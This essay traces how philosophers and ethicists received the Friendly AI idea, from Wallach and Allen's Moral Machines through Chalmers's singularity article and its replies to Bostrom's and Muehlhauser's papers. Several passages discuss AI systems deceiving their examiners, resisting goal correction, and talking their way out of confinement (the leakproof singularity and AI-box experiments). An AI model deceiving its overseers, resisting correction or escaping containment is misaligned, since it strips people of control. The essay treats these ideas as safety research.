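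A blogger who reviewed the book thought it mostly accurate about what other people had proposed but complacent about superhuman AI. As an example, the reviewer cited an argument Wallach and Allen mention, that any AI would value human beings because their varied ideas would help it search for new ones. The reviewer asked what would stop such an AI from tampering with human minds to make them more varied still. This is a good objection, and the argument has the same fault as Hibbard's 2001 design. An AI that wants variety has a use for people but no reason to leave them as they are, and it might get more variety from something else.

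Wallach and Allen were confident about when a superhuman machine might be built, but they did not claim that it would be safe, and reporting reassuring arguments does not amount to endorsing them. The charge of complacency is fair only to the extent that a chapter about the dangers of superhuman AI should have tested those arguments as well as reported them.

The same reviewer found the discussion of Friendly AI's advocates "a bit confused". Wallach and Allen had wondered whether these advocates were trying to calm people's fears about AI, but the reviewer had seen them consistently trying to alarm AI researchers. The reviewer's account fits the texts better. *What is Friendly AI?* reassures readers that machines will not resent their makers as machines in films do, but it also warns that a powerful machine will not be benevolent by default. A reader who remembered only the point about films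 could easily think Friendly AI was meant to reassure people.

### A name for the whole field and for one camp

Wallach and Allen used the term "Friendly AI" in two incompatible ways. When Wallach presented the book in December 2008 at a colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons", he said that people called the new field machine ethics, machine morality, artificial ethics, computational ethics, friendly AI and robo-ethics. In this sense, Friendly AI is a synonym for machine ethics, and a robot that checks with a nurse before giving medicine would count as an example, however limited its intelligence.

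Wallach was still using the term this way more than four years later. *Engineering for Responsibility* (Wallach 2013), his slides for a conference in Arizona, includes Friendly AI in a list of six names under the heading "Mapping a New Field of Inquiry". Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) similarly listed it among eleven variants of the study of ethics for machines, citing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. They evidently did not mean the variants as exact synonyms, since the list also includes "robot rights", which is about what people owe to machines.

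The grouping is partly justified, because all these researchers wanted machines to behave acceptably. But it leaves out what made Friendly AI a separate problem: the machine would be more intelligent than its makers, it could rewrite itself, and probably nobody could stop it once it had gone wrong.

Wallach and Allen drew that distinction themselves in a chapter for *Robot Ethics*, an MIT Press collection dated 2012. They described two separate groups concerned with the safety of robots: the machine ethics community and "the singularitarians (friendly AI)", of whom the Singularity Institute was the main example. They accurately reported that people at the Institute were concerned with the dangers that AI systems smarter than humans posed to humanity's existence.

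The label "singularitarians" still ties the safety problem to a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Wallach and Allen attributed the split between the two groups to their different expectations about progress, and placed the more radical group among those who believed human-like and superhuman systems would arrive soon. Yudkowsky did expect AI early, but the argument for planning ahead that he had given McCullagh did not depend on an early date.

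Wallach combined both usages in 2019. He said that other people had been working on machine ethics under the title of friendly AI, a term he credited to Yudkowsky. He said the "real difference" was that the Friendly AI group wanted to manage or tame superintelligence, while the machine ethicists were thinking about first steps. This is a clear account of how the two projects differed, except that "tame" does not quite describe a proposal to give the machine good goals from the start.

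### The reply to Friendly AI's supporters

The *Robot Ethics* chapter answers several objections to *Moral Machines*, including the charge that the book had not given Friendly AI the attention it deserved. Wallach's own use of "Friendly AI" as another name for the field strengthened this charge, because a book that maps the field should then cover Friendly AI properly.

In their two-paragraph reply, Allen and Wallach picked out two lines of work at the Singularity Institute: mathematical models that could give probabilities for how AI might develop, and Yudkowsky's "motivationally stable goal systems" for advanced AI, though they named none of his texts. A goal system is stable in this sense if the AI keeps the same goals while it improves itself. Stability alone does not make a machine friendly, since the car factory AI that resists a change of colour also has a stable goal.

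Allen and Wallach accepted that satisfactory predictions or stable goals would have obvious value for artificial moral agents, but asked whether anybody would develop them and what other technical thresholds would have to be crossed first. They drew a comparison with machine learning, which they thought would be tremendously useful for teaching machines moral skills. But "until sophisticated machine learning strategies are developed, discussing their application is speculative", they wrote, and they clearly meant the same to hold for stable goals.

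This is a good reason to leave an unfinished technique out of practical advice to engineers, but a weaker reason to pass quickly over the problem the technique is meant to solve. Yudkowsky used the example of the green cars to show why a machine might resist correction, although he had no working goal system to offer. Wallach and Allen also wrote most of their own book about machines that nobody had built. They could reply that functional morality was much closer to existing technology than superintelligence was, but that is again an argument about timing.

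One participant in an online discussion of the chapter defended the reply, saying that nobody knows what an advanced AI will look like. It might work more like a brain than like an agent that maximises a utility function, in which case much of the theory of friendliness might not apply. The participant thought it would be better to first build and study a machine less intelligent than a human. Another participant answered that lessons from a weak machine might not hold for a stronger one. This person added that it is hard to tell how intelligent a program is without running it, and that one cleverer than expected might mislead the people examining it. The defender thought this unlikely, finding it difficult to imagine a jump straight past the intelligence of dogs and people.

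Both sides had a point, because experience with weak machines is valuable but least informative about deception. A machine too weak to deceive its examiners gives them no practice in detecting deception. How much this matters depends on how many stages separate such a machine from a dangerous one, which Halevy and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about in 2001.

Allen and Wallach ended their reply by welcoming further collaboration between the two communities. Muehlhauser and Helm, who both worked for the Singularity Institute, had already addressed machine ethicists directly in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They used thought experiments from moral philosophy to argue that it is very difficult to specify what people want. Their paper shows that the Institute wanted to join the discussion, not that machine ethicists had accepted its view.

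### Allen's essay in the New York Times

Allen reached a far larger audience on Christmas Day 2011, when the New York Times published his essay *The Future of Moral Machines* on its website. The essay begins with a robot that walks into a bar, orders a screwdriver and might then demand the money in the till. Allen then discusses the singularity, which he describes as a threshold at which machines of superhuman intelligence suddenly appear.

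Allen wrote that "many Singularitarians assume a lot", above all that intelligence is fundamentally a matter of computation. He added that the optimists among them expected machines to be "essentially friendly" to people. He was sceptical about the singularity and thought that, even if artificial intelligence was possible, "friendly A.I." would need considerable scientific progress on several fronts.

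Yudkowsky had argued the opposite, that a superintelligence would not be friendly by default. Allen's sentence is not false, because he attributed the optimism only to some singularitarians, and some people did expect good results more or less automatically. But in the next paragraph he used Yudkowsky's term without mentioning Yudkowsky's argument, so a newspaper reader would naturally conclude that "friendly A.I." was the optimists' name for the machines they expected.

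Allen knew better than the essay's wording suggests, since he and Wallach described the Institute as worried about humanity's existence in their *Robot Ethics* chapter, published at about the same time. The wording is more likely the result of compressing a side issue into a few lines than of ignorance. But it resembles the suggestion in *Moral Machines* that Friendly AI's advocates were trying to calm people down.

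Yudkowsky would have accepted Allen's other claim, that friendly AI needs much more science, since he had told Hibbard in 2003 that he did not have a finished theory. But while Allen thought the missing science made the subject remote, Yudkowsky thought it was the danger, because researchers might learn to build a powerful machine before they learned to give it good goals.

Allen supported his scepticism with recent research on the brain and on how bodies and surroundings shape thought, which had weakened the idea that the mind is a digital computer. This research counts against forecasts of human intelligence in machines that rely only on faster computers. It counts much less against the argument for Friendly AI, because a machine could work quite unlike a brain and still be very good at finding ways to reach its goal.

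When the National Humanities Center hosted a discussion of the essay, a commenter named Art Allen objected on this point. He wrote that he knew of no serious AI researcher who believed such machines would be friendly, and that AI would at first be as indifferent to its users as a desktop computer. Yudkowsky also expected indifference, but he thought it would be deadly in a machine with enough power. Colin Allen, who was no relation to the commenter, replied about a different sentence and did not address friendliness.

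He did explain to other commenters why he avoided what he called "sci fi". He was interested in the next five to ten years, and was confident that no machine in that period would have moral rights or be a moral agent in the full sense. He had recently heard applied ethicists regret focusing so much on human cloning that they missed the problems of implanting several embryos at once until a woman gave birth to eight babies. He thought people should consider both near and distant problems, and said he was trying to correct an imbalance.

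The embryo story is a good warning about where ethicists put their attention. Allen wanted to correct the balance between practical machine ethics and a flood of writing about robot rights, uploaded minds and dates for the singularity. But by his own reasoning, how to give a superintelligence good goals was a neglected problem too. Very few people were working on it, as Yudkowsky had found when he looked for major works to cite in 2006.

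*Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), a post on the book's companion blog, noted that his essay had drawn 129 comments on the newspaper's site and praised his summary of the field. Three days after the essay appeared, Kurzweil's website quoted his scepticism about the singularity and friendly AI in *The future of moral machines* (2011), although Kurzweil was the best-known optimist on the subject. The same website had published *What is Friendly AI?* ten years earlier.

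Wallach made a similar argument in his introduction to an issue of *Philosophy Now* on machine morality. He wrote that futurology offered illuminating thought experiments but was highly speculative because AI was still so primitive. For the foreseeable future, he expected the field to concentrate on making autonomous systems safe and getting them to act in ways that "reflect human values". Yudkowsky could have described his own aim in the same words, without the limit to the foreseeable future. The political scientist Charles Rubin, who wrote about *Moral Machines* in *The New Atlantis*, later questioned this shared aim.

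### How the two communities met

Wallach later found that AI researchers had neglected machine ethics in turn. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held its first conference in Puerto Rico. Wallach recalled that he and Jim Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, were the only people there who had been active in machine ethics, and he described the two of them as "backbenchers". AI researchers at the meeting were discussing "value alignment", and he realised that most of them had little or no idea that the field of machine ethics had ever existed.

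Wallach then won a grant from the Future of Life Institute and co-chaired three annual workshops for AI researchers, engineers and philosophers with Russell and the computer scientist Bart Selman. According to *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, AAAS's summary of a 2016 talk, he complained that researchers in AI and neighbouring fields worked in "intellectual silos" and often repeated one another's work. He recommended spending a tenth of AI and robotics research funding on studying and managing the effects on society.

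Value alignment researchers had not heard of machine ethics because the two fields were isolated from each other. The earlier neglect of Friendly AI had a different cause, since Wallach and Allen knew about it, described it and set it aside because they thought it premature.

By 2019 Wallach believed that the two projects were converging. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, described a machine that would study books, films and conversations, build a detailed picture of each person's preferences, and extrapolate to humanity as a whole. This is close to coherent extrapolated volition. Wallach objected only to the description's opening words, "if we had". He said that to get such a machine, engineers would first have to teach simpler ones what a preference or a norm is and how it applies in different contexts. Value alignment researchers had begun with small experiments of this kind, which he considered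 to be, in effect, machine ethics experiments.

Wallach was probably right that both groups had to begin with the machines available to them. But similar experiments at the start do not show that the problems stay similar later. The Friendly AI argument was about a machine that nobody could correct, whereas people can see and correct the mistake when a weak machine misunderstands a norm.

Perry also asked for examples of machine ethics in use. "There really isn't much," Wallach answered, and he called both machine ethics and value alignment "somewhat futuristic". In their reply in *Robot Ethics*, he and Allen had treated their own project as practical and stable goal systems as speculative. Wallach's answer, given a decade after *Moral Machines*, weakens that reply, because neither approach had produced much that engineers could use.

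Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that the value alignment researchers' mathematical methods would not, on their own, produce machines that people could trust, and that designers should also aim for something like virtue. An academic collection on the ethics of AI later printed their chapter in its section on superintelligence, directly after one by Yudkowsky and colleagues.

Wallach and Allen most recently looked back on the book in a 2022 Carnegie Council podcast. Wallach remembered critics accusing them of a "failure of imagination" because they had not discussed a time when machines would be at least as smart as people. He defended the choice, saying that programmers could no longer predict what some machines would do, and that he and Allen had treated human-level AI and full moral agency as distant aspirations.

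Allen said they had taken another criticism more seriously. Deborah Johnson, who studies the ethics of computing, had asked why they concentrated on autonomous machines when people and machines act together and people usually decide what the machines are for. As he recalled, their *Robot Ethics* chapter had said this was the one kind of criticism they had not really dealt with in their book. He therefore seems to have thought that the few pages on the singularity adequately answered Friendly AI's supporters.

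Wallach and Allen also discussed a disagreement they had kept out of the book, which they had written by consensus. Allen thinks people should in principle be able to build a machine with full moral agency. Wallach doubts that a computer can have some of the abilities that refined moral judgement requires. If he is right, that is not reassuring for Friendly AI, because a machine that cannot make good moral judgements might still be extremely good at planning, and Yudkowsky warned about machines of that kind.

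Allen suggested going back to the book to see how wrong he and Wallach had been about technology, since they had tried to consider only improvements that were already foreseeable. He remembered that they had written about how poor speech recognition was. He recalled that Apple had added the voice assistant Siri to the iPhone within about 18 months, which he said he would not have predicted.

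## Philosophy journals and handbooks

Wallach and Allen discussed superintelligence only briefly because they thought it remote. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, wrote a 59-page article about it, *The Singularity* (2010), in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, although he thought it might be centuries away. He asked whether an intelligence explosion was likely, how people could steer one towards a good outcome, and whether a person could survive the transfer of their mind to a computer.

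In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) recalled that he first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He returned to the subject because he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and he thanked Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, for comments on the article. But Chalmers worked at the Australian National University and was writing for academics, who had mostly ignored the idea. He called their resistance "a shame" and guessed that the subject's speculative flavour had put them off.

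### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers used three labels. *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
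3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

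Chalmers gave two main arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He supported the second premise by arguing that engineers can usually improve a method once it works, for instance by refining a learning algorithm. He noted exceptions, since emulating a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent, and having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

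The third premise is Good's idea of 1965, and Chalmers identified the assumption on which it rests. He called it the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Now suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. The total growth is then

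1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In one such case, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point, however many generations follow. He still expected small gains to have large effects, and pointed out that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance.

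He measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, which let him set aside the dispute about whether machines can really think. A machine that only appears to be superintelligent would transform the world just as thoroughly. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, since people might decide not to build such machines. He had discussed this possibility with cadets and staff at West Point, whose consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then probably build it first.

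### What the machines should value

Chalmers distinguished between outcomes that are good for oneself and the people one cares about, and outcomes that are good from a neutral standpoint. Replacing humanity with machines would plausibly be bad in the first sense. He saw a case for calling it good in the second, at least for someone who thinks that the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. The definition of Friendly AI settles this question by requiring a benefit to people.

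Chalmers agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger. He expected disaster if a powerful machine had the wrong values, even if those values were not hostile. He wrote that if a machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. *What is Friendly AI?* had made the same claim on a futurist's website in 2001.

Chalmers first suggested starting with emulated or enhanced human brains if possible. These would inherit human values, with faults that people at least understand. He suggested that other machines should value human survival and well-being, obey human commands, and care about things that people care about, such as justice and peace. He described two ways to do this. A machine could value the fulfilment of human values, but it might then fulfil them by changing them, the fault Hibbard admitted in his own design two years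 later. Or it could value the same things directly, in which case it might compete with people for them.

How a machine is built also matters. Programmers can set a utility function directly, but if they use learning or artificial evolution, they can only reward or select certain behaviour. Chalmers worried most about evolved machines, because success in reproducing does not make a machine likely to defer to another species.

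He used the term Friendly AI in discussing how to preserve good values from one generation of machines to the next. Citing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, he wrote that some proponents of the singularity advocate "provably friendly AI", meaning systems that people can prove will always have certain benign values and will create only systems that share them. He thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to come about this way, but called the approach "a sort of ideal that we might aim for".

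Chalmers mentions *Creating Friendly AI* in two footnotes. In one, he recommends it as a far more extensive treatment of most of the issues in his section on values. In the other, he cautions that its advice requires a particular goal-based architecture, and that people may first reach AI in another way. He credited the document to the Singularity Institute, so his readers could not tell that Yudkowsky had written both it and the 2008 chapter. His reference list includes four of Yudkowsky's other writings, but not *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. On his web page *papers on AI and computation*, Chalmers later described this part of the article as "some discussion of AI safety issues", using a newer name for the subject.

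The Institute hoped for proofs, so Chalmers's description was fair to its later work, but the description leaves out the main idea of the 2001 document, that an AI should treat its own goals as possibly mistaken. In his account, designers choose the values and then try to keep them from changing. A proof that the values will never change would be welcome only if the designers had chosen well.

Chalmers also proposed a "cautious intelligence explosion". Designers would give the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors, study those machines, and permit the next generation only if they were satisfied. He admitted that this was very far from foolproof. The designers would at first need to get only that aversion right, rather than a complete set of human values, but the plan would depend on it.

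### Whether intelligence brings good values

This planning assumes that a machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any values. Chalmers associated the assumption with the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason does not determine what anyone should want. Immanuel Kant held instead that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent beings are also more rational, then an intelligence explosion would also bring a morality explosion. Designers would find it harder to set the values of later machines, but those machines might have better values than their designers.

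Yudkowsky had believed something similar in 1998, when he expected a superintelligence to discard any goal it could not justify. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but said he could not be certain. He also gave several reasons not to rely on Kant. A machine might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and that an intelligent machine could lack.

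If designers work on a machine's values and Kant was right, they have probably wasted some effort. The mistake is more serious if they rely on Kant and Hume was right, because they may get a machine that values science and is neutral about people. Chalmers's uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to leave morality to the machines.

### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers wanted external constraints as well. Designers would build the first machines inside a simulated world, observe them there, and release them only if they seemed benign. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" but explained that nobody could achieve it, because observers have to see something and so some information must get out. A superintelligence that could talk to its observers might promise to cure diseases, or work out from human psychology what would persuade them to release it. Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's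 AI-box experiments, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

A machine that could not talk might still learn about the people confining it from human texts or from oddities in the design of its simulated world. Chalmers concluded that if a superintelligence in such a world "wants to escape, it almost certainly will."

Chalmers was more hopeful about weaker machines. He thought designers could probably observe them safely for a while if they built no exits into the simulation and told the machines as little as possible about people. Yudkowsky had advised designers not to count on such a period. Chalmers's plan would help to prolong it, because machines in a simulated world can run no faster than the underlying computer allows.

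But the plan conflicts with Chalmers's advice about values. A machine that knows nothing about human beings cannot learn to care about them, and its keepers cannot see how it would treat humans. They could see whether it was kind to its simulated neighbours, which is useful but indirect evidence. Hibbard had raised a similar difficulty with Yudkowsky in 2003.

### The replies of 2012

Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries. By his rough count, four endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, about eleven more were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three concentrated on how to make a singularity turn out well, while about twelve debated whether one would happen.

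Shulman and Bostrom examined whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that designers could produce intelligence too. Even if intelligence evolves only through extraordinary luck, people would still find themselves on one of the few planets where it happened. Their existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that designers could repeat the process.

Goertzel wrote one of the three commentaries about control. As Chalmers reports it, he proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building another until the risks were better understood. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, somebody would probably have an ordinary machine one level higher, which would make the nanny obsolete. He thought a huge international project might avoid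 this problem, but that a single rogue competitor could ruin it.

The same objection applies to Friendly AI. If building in good values takes much longer than building intelligence alone, the friendly machine will also arrive second. In 2001 the Singularity Institute estimated that the extra effort would be small, and its argument that it could win the race depended heavily on that estimate.

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conflict between people and machines would resemble the conflict between generations, in which older people want to keep their power as younger people take over. Contracts and other familiar institutions let the generations live together. Chalmers answered that people might have too little to offer such powerful machines, and that the machines might have no reason to respect human law. In his 2010 article he had compared the protection machines would give us with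 the protection our laws give ants. He concluded that even Hanson's approach needs machines whose values fall within an appropriate range.

That range may be much wider than the one Friendly AI requires, since a machine can keep a contract without caring about the other party. Hanson's approach is also more promising if there are many machines of similar power, because they might need the same laws to deal with one another, but it offers almost no protection against a single machine far more powerful than everyone else.

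The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy analysed confinement in detail and traced the problem back to work on computer security from 1973. Chalmers praised the article but doubted Yampolskiy's view that people should never release a confined machine, even if they had reason to think it benign. Chalmers wrote that somebody would probably build an unconfined machine sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. *Creating Friendly AI* had based an argument on a similar race to be first.

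The AI researcher Drew McDermott was more dismissive. In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), he objected that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as an increase of at least a fixed size, so the series in his argument could not shrink in this way. This keeps the argument valid but leaves open its premise that machines can keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument that they could, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis.

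He added that speed alone might be enough. A machine that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be many levels beyond us, even if none of its thoughts was cleverer than theirs.

McDermott also thought that people should worry instead about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said much the same about society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a subject can be important even if others are more important. He thought that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

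Outside the symposium, the philosopher Steve Torrance cited Yudkowsky in a 2012 article and called work towards Friendly AI urgent. This was a stronger endorsement than that of Chalmers, who treated provable friendliness as an ideal and did not expect it to come first. However, calling the work urgent did not commit Torrance to the best-known proposal for doing it.

### The Cambridge Handbook chapter

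Philosophers also heard about the problem directly from proponents. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote the chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), edited by Keith Frankish and William Ramsey. Their inclusion shows that the editors considered them suitable guides to the subject, but the chapter is still a proponents' account. The term Friendly AI does not appear in its title, abstract or section headings.

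Bostrom and Yudkowsky start with the example of a bank that uses a learning program to assess mortgage applications and hides each applicant's race from it. The program nevertheless approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it penalises people who have lived in poor districts, but if it is a complicated neural network, it may be impossible to find the reason. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that programs which take over such decisions should be transparent, predictable and hard to manipulate, and that people should know whom to hold responsible. Machine ethicists such as Wallach and Allen had wanted this kind of attention to existing machines.

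Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn to machines that work in many different fields. The designers of a toaster can imagine what will happen to the bread, but Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did. They were confident only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Similarly, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue, the designers of a general AI cannot list its good actions in advance, so they have to check what the machine is trying to achieve and make it predict whether the consequences of its actions will harm people.

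In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky admit that engineers are in an awkward position if they must vouch for an AI's safety without being able to predict its specific behavior. They compare this to telling passengers that you have no idea how an airplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but that "the design is very, very safe".

The chess example shows that people can trust a machine's aim without predicting its behaviour. But it makes the task look easier than it is, because the rules of chess define a win exactly and nobody has an equally exact definition of harm. Programmers can also let a chess machine lose a thousand practice games, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

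Much of the middle of the chapter is about what people might owe to machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon and the other of living cells. They also suggest, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters morally, it should be measured by how long it lasts for the being that has it. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through about 17 minutes in one second.

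Chalmers had warned that switching off a simulation full of conscious machines would be a form of genocide, and suggested running it more slowly if the machines turned out to be dangerous. Under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles, slowing the simulation takes no experience away from its inhabitants. They would not notice the change, and the people running the simulation would have more time to decide what to do.

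In the chapter's last section, on superintelligence, Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against asking whether AIs will be good or evil, as if choosing a film plot. They say the reply should be, "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" They quote Kurzweil's claim that intelligence is inherently impossible to control and answer, again using the example of Gandhi, that a machine able to rewrite itself need not want to become hostile.

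They also offer advice for existing research, as they think Bayesian methods are more likely than artificial evolution to produce machines whose goals stay predictable as the machines improve themselves. They call this controversial, but it gave other researchers a specific claim to dispute.

### The article in *Think*

Bostrom's other contribution was *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), a seven-page article in *Think*, a journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy. Muehlhauser ran MIRI, and Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They named these as the two institutes working most directly on the problem, and recommended outreach to philanthropists as one of three kinds of useful work. The journal printed their positions below the article, where a careful reader could see that they worked for the institutes they had named.

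Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe a Friendly AI as one whose utility function encodes "human (or at least humane) values". This is more specific than Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, which left the mechanism open. They call building one challenging but possibly achievable. Muehlhauser and Helm had discussed the difficulty at much greater length.

Most of Muehlhauser and Bostrom's case for the danger was familiar by 2014, but they gave a useful explanation of why the change might be sudden. Chalmers had argued that software was the main bottleneck. Muehlhauser and Bostrom pointed out that computers would keep getting cheaper while researchers worked on the software, so when somebody found the right algorithms, there could be enough hardware to run more copies of the AI than there were people. They called this a "computing overhang". A long delay in software could therefore make the transition faster.

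They then answered several objections, including the claim that more intelligent machines will also be more moral. They replied that a machine can search for the best plan to achieve any goal, from curing a disease to calculating the digits of pi. Intelligence and motivation are therefore "logically orthogonal axes along which possible artificial intellects can vary freely". They called it "sheer anthropomorphism" to expect morality from intelligence, and added that the two don't always go together even in humans, since some intelligent people are immoral and some unintelligent people are thoroughly decent.

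The argument about planning is strong. It shows how a machine could be extremely capable and have a worthless goal, since searching for plans doesn't require the goal to be good. But intelligence and motives could be logically independent and still be correlated. A tall person can weigh less than a short one, yet tall people usually weigh more. The methods that produce intelligent machines might likewise tend to produce certain motives, good or bad. The examples of clever villains and kind simpletons show only that the connection is imperfect in humans.

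Muehlhauser and Bostrom also sounded more certain than Chalmers, whose 2012 reply they cited as having responded to many of the objections. In 2010, Chalmers had said of this objection that he favoured Hume's side but could not be certain. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's argument needs only the weaker claim that good values will not reliably appear by themselves, which Chalmers had accepted.

They were more moderate than Yudkowsky had been in 2001 about confining a machine. They argued that human intelligence would probably lose to superhuman intelligence, and that confining one machine would only delay the danger, because less cautious teams would be close behind. But they thought confinement might be a useful extra precaution during development, and they listed safe confinement methods among the problems worth studying.

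Muehlhauser and Bostrom also considered whether people should give way to machines as parents give way to their children, a comparison Hanson had made. The roboticist Hans Moravec had called future robots our "mind children". Muehlhauser and Bostrom answered with a joke about children who kill and eat their parents, then argued that even someone willing to sacrifice humanity for a greater good would have to make sure that the machines achieved one. Otherwise humanity's successors might be nothing but computers working on the Riemann Hypothesis. The same argument applies to the neutral standpoint that Chalmers described, because intelligence and complexity alone may not make a future valuable.

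Muehlhauser and Bostrom did not want machines to preserve present values forever. They gave the example of a superintelligence with the values of the ancient Greeks, making the same point Russell and Norvig made with their AI of 1800. They described coherent extrapolated volition as one possible solution, but did not name it or cite Yudkowsky's essay, and said that philosophers had wrestled with the approach for decades. This was a sensible way to introduce the idea to philosophers, but it hid who had proposed applying it to machines and how provisional Yudkowsky had considered that proposal.

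They answered the objection that it was too early to start by arguing that economic incentives favour speed over safety. They also quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said that scientists pursue a "technically sweet" idea first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. These points explain why people might start too late, but they do not show that early work can succeed. Readers had to judge that from the article's list of open questions, which included how to extract a coherent utility function from inconsistent human behaviour and how a machine can keep its goals when its model of the world changes. Both questions are clear enough to start work on without knowing what the first superintelligence will look like.

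### Philosophers who replied

*Why friendly AIs won’t be that friendly* (Boyles and Joaquin 2020) replied to Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Think* article, which had argued that humanity's survival depends on making superintelligent machines friendly. Boyles and Joaquin offered what they considered a more natural and bleaker view: if such machines do arise, "they won’t be that friendly". Their three-page note first appeared online in 2019 in "Curmudgeon Corner", a section of the journal *AI & Society* for short, opinionated columns.

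Taken literally, the title is almost a contradiction, because a machine that turns out to be unfriendly is not a Friendly AI. The claim makes better sense as a prediction that attempts to build one will fail. Muehlhauser and Bostrom could accept much of this, since they said only that success may be possible. The prediction also does not refute their title, because people can need something they are unlikely to get. A poor chance of success may be a reason to try harder or to avoid building the machines.

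Boyles and Joaquin also cite a paper on Hume's view that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". That view would be a serious problem for a machine that had to deduce morality from facts alone. It is a much smaller problem for the design in the *Think* article, where programmers supply the aim of respecting human values and the machine needs facts only to find out what those values are. Specifying that aim correctly is a separate difficulty, and a better reason for pessimism.

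Later philosophers continued both arguments that Chalmers had left open. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, returned to the possibility that great intelligence brings good values. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objected to the goal itself, arguing that people should not want to be the pets of superintelligent computers. Chalmers had already written in 2010 that living as inferiors beside superintelligent machines would threaten to diminish the significance of our lives, even if the machines valued our happiness above all else. He preferred that people become superintelligent themselves.

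## A law review article and two essays in The New Atlantis

In *Accelerating AI*, John McGinnis (2010) asked what the American government should do about Friendly AI, whereas most of the philosophers who discussed it asked whether it was possible or desirable. McGinnis taught law at Northwestern University, and his essay appeared on 19 April 2010 in the online companion to the university's law review. A year later The New Atlantis, an American quarterly about technology and politics, printed two essays that were much less supportive of the idea. All three pieces relied on *Creating Friendly AI*, and none mentioned coherent extrapolated volition or the 2008 chapter.

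### McGinnis's case against a ban

McGinnis thought governments might restrict AI out of fear that machines would escape human control or make war more destructive. He considered both fears exaggerated, but he called it "quite plausible" that AI would match and then surpass human intelligence, and he expected computers to equal the brain's hardware capacity between 2025 and 2030.

Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 for relinquishment, or giving up the technologies that could lead to such machines. McGinnis replied that if the United States gave them up alone, rogue states would have more reason to develop them. He added that a worldwide treaty would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament and would be harder to inspect, because AI has many possible routes and "research can be done in a garage," while the few ways to build a nuclear bomb all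 need large facilities.

Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath, like the Hippocratic oath, not to work on AI that could displace humanity. McGinnis expected many to refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast, and he expected governments and companies to press the others to break their word. He argued that even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath would struggle, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will move AI forward.

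That last difficulty would apply to any ban on research, however well inspectors enforced it. The point about garages is weaker, because Hibbard's draft law of 2003 would have controlled large clusters of chips, which are much easier to find than a programmer. McGinnis did not consider such a limit, though it would only have delayed the research if computers kept getting cheaper as he predicted.

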